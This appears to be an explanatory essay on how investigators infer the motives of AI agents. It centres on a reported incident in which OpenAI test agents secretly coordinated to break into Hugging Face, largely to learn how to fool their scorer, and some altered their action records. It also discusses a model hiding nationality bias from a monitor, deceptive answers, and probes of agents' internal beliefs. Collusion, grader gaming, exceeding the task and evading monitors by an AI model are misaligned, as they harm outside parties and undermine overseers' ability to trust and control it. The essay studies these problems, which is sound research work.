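In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Anyone who knew only the effects would probably guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their exercises.

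*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives a different explanation. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

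The agents' circumstances support this. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete in the required way, and many were confident of this. They had already found a way to produce the answer the scorer would look for, but they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the answer by other means. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to many of them, but they might have learned how to fool the scorer by finding out more about it.

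As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that second check. An investigator who assumed the agents knew this would have been baffled by their behaviour, because they could simply have handed in the answers they had. Their motive makes sense only given their false belief that the check existed.

METR also used AI to label the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning. It chose 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and each agent could have more than one reason.

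| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling system had to assign each agent one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might study old attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. If 15 of the 100 agents were wrongly assigned to the scorer when they belonged under solutions or records, the two reasons were about equally common.

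Such mistakes are quite possible. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

In about 7% of the records, an agent had at some point made the record show a different action from the one it took, though METR found only small and obvious trials of this technique. But the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore have been more reliable than the recorded actions.

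Nothing on METR's list resembles a wish to harm Hugging Face. The agents wanted access as a means, and often noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yet at least one agent refused to take part, and another gave up a plan to email a real researcher after a different agent objected that this would be manipulative. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents don't fit the strict definition of indifference very well, because some appear to have given outsiders' interests a little weight, though rarely enough to change what they did.

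It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that could help only the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it thought that score was already lost, and many did think so. One reasoned that its utility was perhaps "already near zero", so sacrifice was rational. Another hesitated because it still had resources left, but went ahead because of the value to the group. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to cooperate in some settings, so their apparent generosity might be a habit. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

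### Habit or plan

Smith and colleagues think the same doubt affects most examples of AI deception. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. AI safety researchers worry most about the poker player's kind of deception, because an agent that plans to mislead people could also plan around their attempts to catch it.

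A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit.

Investigators have studied a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The rejected applicants would fare the same whether the model was planning to hide its reasons or had only acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

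In another example, a user told Google's Gemma model that a correct answer to a biology question would help him build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter looks like a lie told for a good cause, but a competent attempt to deceive the user would not have included that explanation. Smith and colleagues think the response may have come from a conflict between refusing and following the single-letter instruction.

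Observers can assume that most animal behaviour serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and use that assumption to work out what an animal believes from what it does. With language models, they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. Much of what models do is produce text, so a plain conversation may contain no separate action to compare with the words. If a model says two contradictory things, it isn't obvious which one it believes.

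In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute drew a warning from animal research. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught apes to sign and reported that the animals were using language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers took this as a new compound word, but she may just have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that he was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made.

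Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming" risks repeating the mistakes of ape-language research. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes behaviour in words that already assume a human motive. They don't claim that scheming is impossible. Their criticism fits the publicity about a single blackmailing model better than it fits the full experiment, in which researchers removed the threat and the conflict of goals in turn. Researchers can also run a model a hundred times from the same starting point, which they couldn't do with Nim the chimpanzee. The criticism of wording is harder to answer, since even "blackmail" describes a purpose as well as a message.

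### Recovering values that somebody assigned

Researchers can test how well they infer motives only if they already know what the motives are. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) therefore assigned motives to characters and told a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play them exploring a grid of rooms. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine being good, neutral or evil with being lawful, neutral or chaotic. Starace and Soule then trained other programs to identify each character's motivation and belief system from its actions.

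The programs identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. One type of program identified the belief system only 24% of the time and the best did so 34.0% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The gap looks even larger when measured in bits. Identifying one of four equally likely motivations takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the programs recovered 1.95 of them. Identifying one of nine belief systems takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and the best program recovered 0.52, or about 16%.

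It was easy to see that an operator of the dam wanted electricity, but much harder to see how much it cared about the villagers. Starace and Soule explain that a character seeking wealth keeps picking things up, whereas one that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return, or want an ally.

Evil characters were the easiest to recognise. The best program identified 59.4% of the "chaotic evil" characters but only 23.2% of the "lawful neutral" ones, and averaged 30.5% across the three good types. It often mistook good characters for neutral ones. If these results held more widely, observers would find it easier to spot malice than to tell decency from indifference, which is the distinction that matters for an agent that has so far done no harm.

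The "correct" answers in this experiment are the instructions given to the model, however, and a model can follow instructions badly. In one published example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character the chance to abuse helpless prisoners. The character reports him to the authorities, saying that the sobbing sounds urgent. The scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for fidelity to the profile. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training often kept it from playing the villain. Some of the programs' failures may therefore be due to Llama's poor acting, since no observer could infer an evil character from conduct that wasn't evil.

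The exact figures also depend on which language model plays the characters. When Starace and Soule used other models, the same programs did worse, even though a separate judge found the performances about as faithful. A monitor that has learned how one model behaves when it is greedy or malicious may miss the same trait in another.

### Looking for the agent's map

An agent that goes the wrong way may want to be somewhere else or may be mistaken about where things are. Investigators often can't tell which from its behaviour alone, as with the keeper who opened the wrong gate because of a false belief about flood walls. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity.

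Researchers asked an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through mazes to a marked square. The model could see the whole maze, so the researchers could compare each step it took with the best possible one. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

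Then they blocked the way with a locked door and added a key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it nearer to the key. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

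An observer might infer that the model had come to value keys. But the model might instead have read many descriptions of games in which keys open doors, and gone toward this key without having a goal it would serve. Deciding between these explanations would take further tests, such as checking whether the model still goes for the key when it has to give up something noticeable to get it.

Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs that estimate a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several of the agent's planned steps. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its internal activity contained less information about the general layout and more about the next move.

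An investigator with such a map can judge an agent by what it believed. If the agent walks away from the goal but its internal map places the goal in that direction, it was probably mistaken. If the map is right and the agent still walks away, it may want something else or plan badly. The dam's investigators would learn a great deal if they could check whether the operator's internal map showed people in the village.

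A maze is far simpler than a valley, and the researchers already knew the goal because they had set it. A probe can also find information that a model holds but doesn't use. To build a probe for something like deceit, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceitful or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. They add that a model may have no single internal mechanism for deceiving people, just as a chess program can repeatedly play a certain kind of trap without containing any representation of it.

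### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Shows what the agent reliably does and brings about | Different motives can lead to the same acts |
| Altered scenarios | Show which features of a situation the act depends on | A change can also alter what the agent believes, or reveal that it is in a test |
| Written reasoning | Can reveal beliefs and purposes that the acts leave open | The agent may omit its real reasons or play a part, and readers may misjudge what it wrote |
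| Internal measurements | Can reveal what the agent represents without saying so | The agent may not use that information, and researchers may mislabel it |

Altered scenarios were the most useful evidence in settling the argument over shutdown, because DeepMind's researchers could name a change that would reveal a strong wish to survive, if there was one. Written reasoning was more useful in the Hugging Face case, where the same break-in could have served either purpose. Smith and colleagues consider such reasoning sound evidence for 2025 models, whose most sophisticated deceptions relied on writing out their plans. They expect it to become less reliable if later models can plan without writing, or write in a code that people can't read.

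Several kinds of evidence together can be much stronger than one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent's behaviour, its response to an altered scenario and its written reasoning are each three times as probable if it made a mistake as if it didn't care about the victims. If the three are independent, together they favour a mistake by

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

to 1. But an agent that had recognised the investigation could have produced all three as parts of one performance. The second and third would then add nothing to the first, and the ratio would still be 3 to 1. Internal measurements are valuable partly because an agent may find them harder to stage.

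According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It has called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that investigators have more than records to work with. Training data could show, for instance, whether agents that helped one another had learned to do so as a habit.

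Investigators could test METR's conclusion about Hugging Face directly by running the models, giving the agents a full description of the scorer beforehand, and seeing whether they still broke in. If the agents had wanted only that information, most of them should no longer try to break in. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
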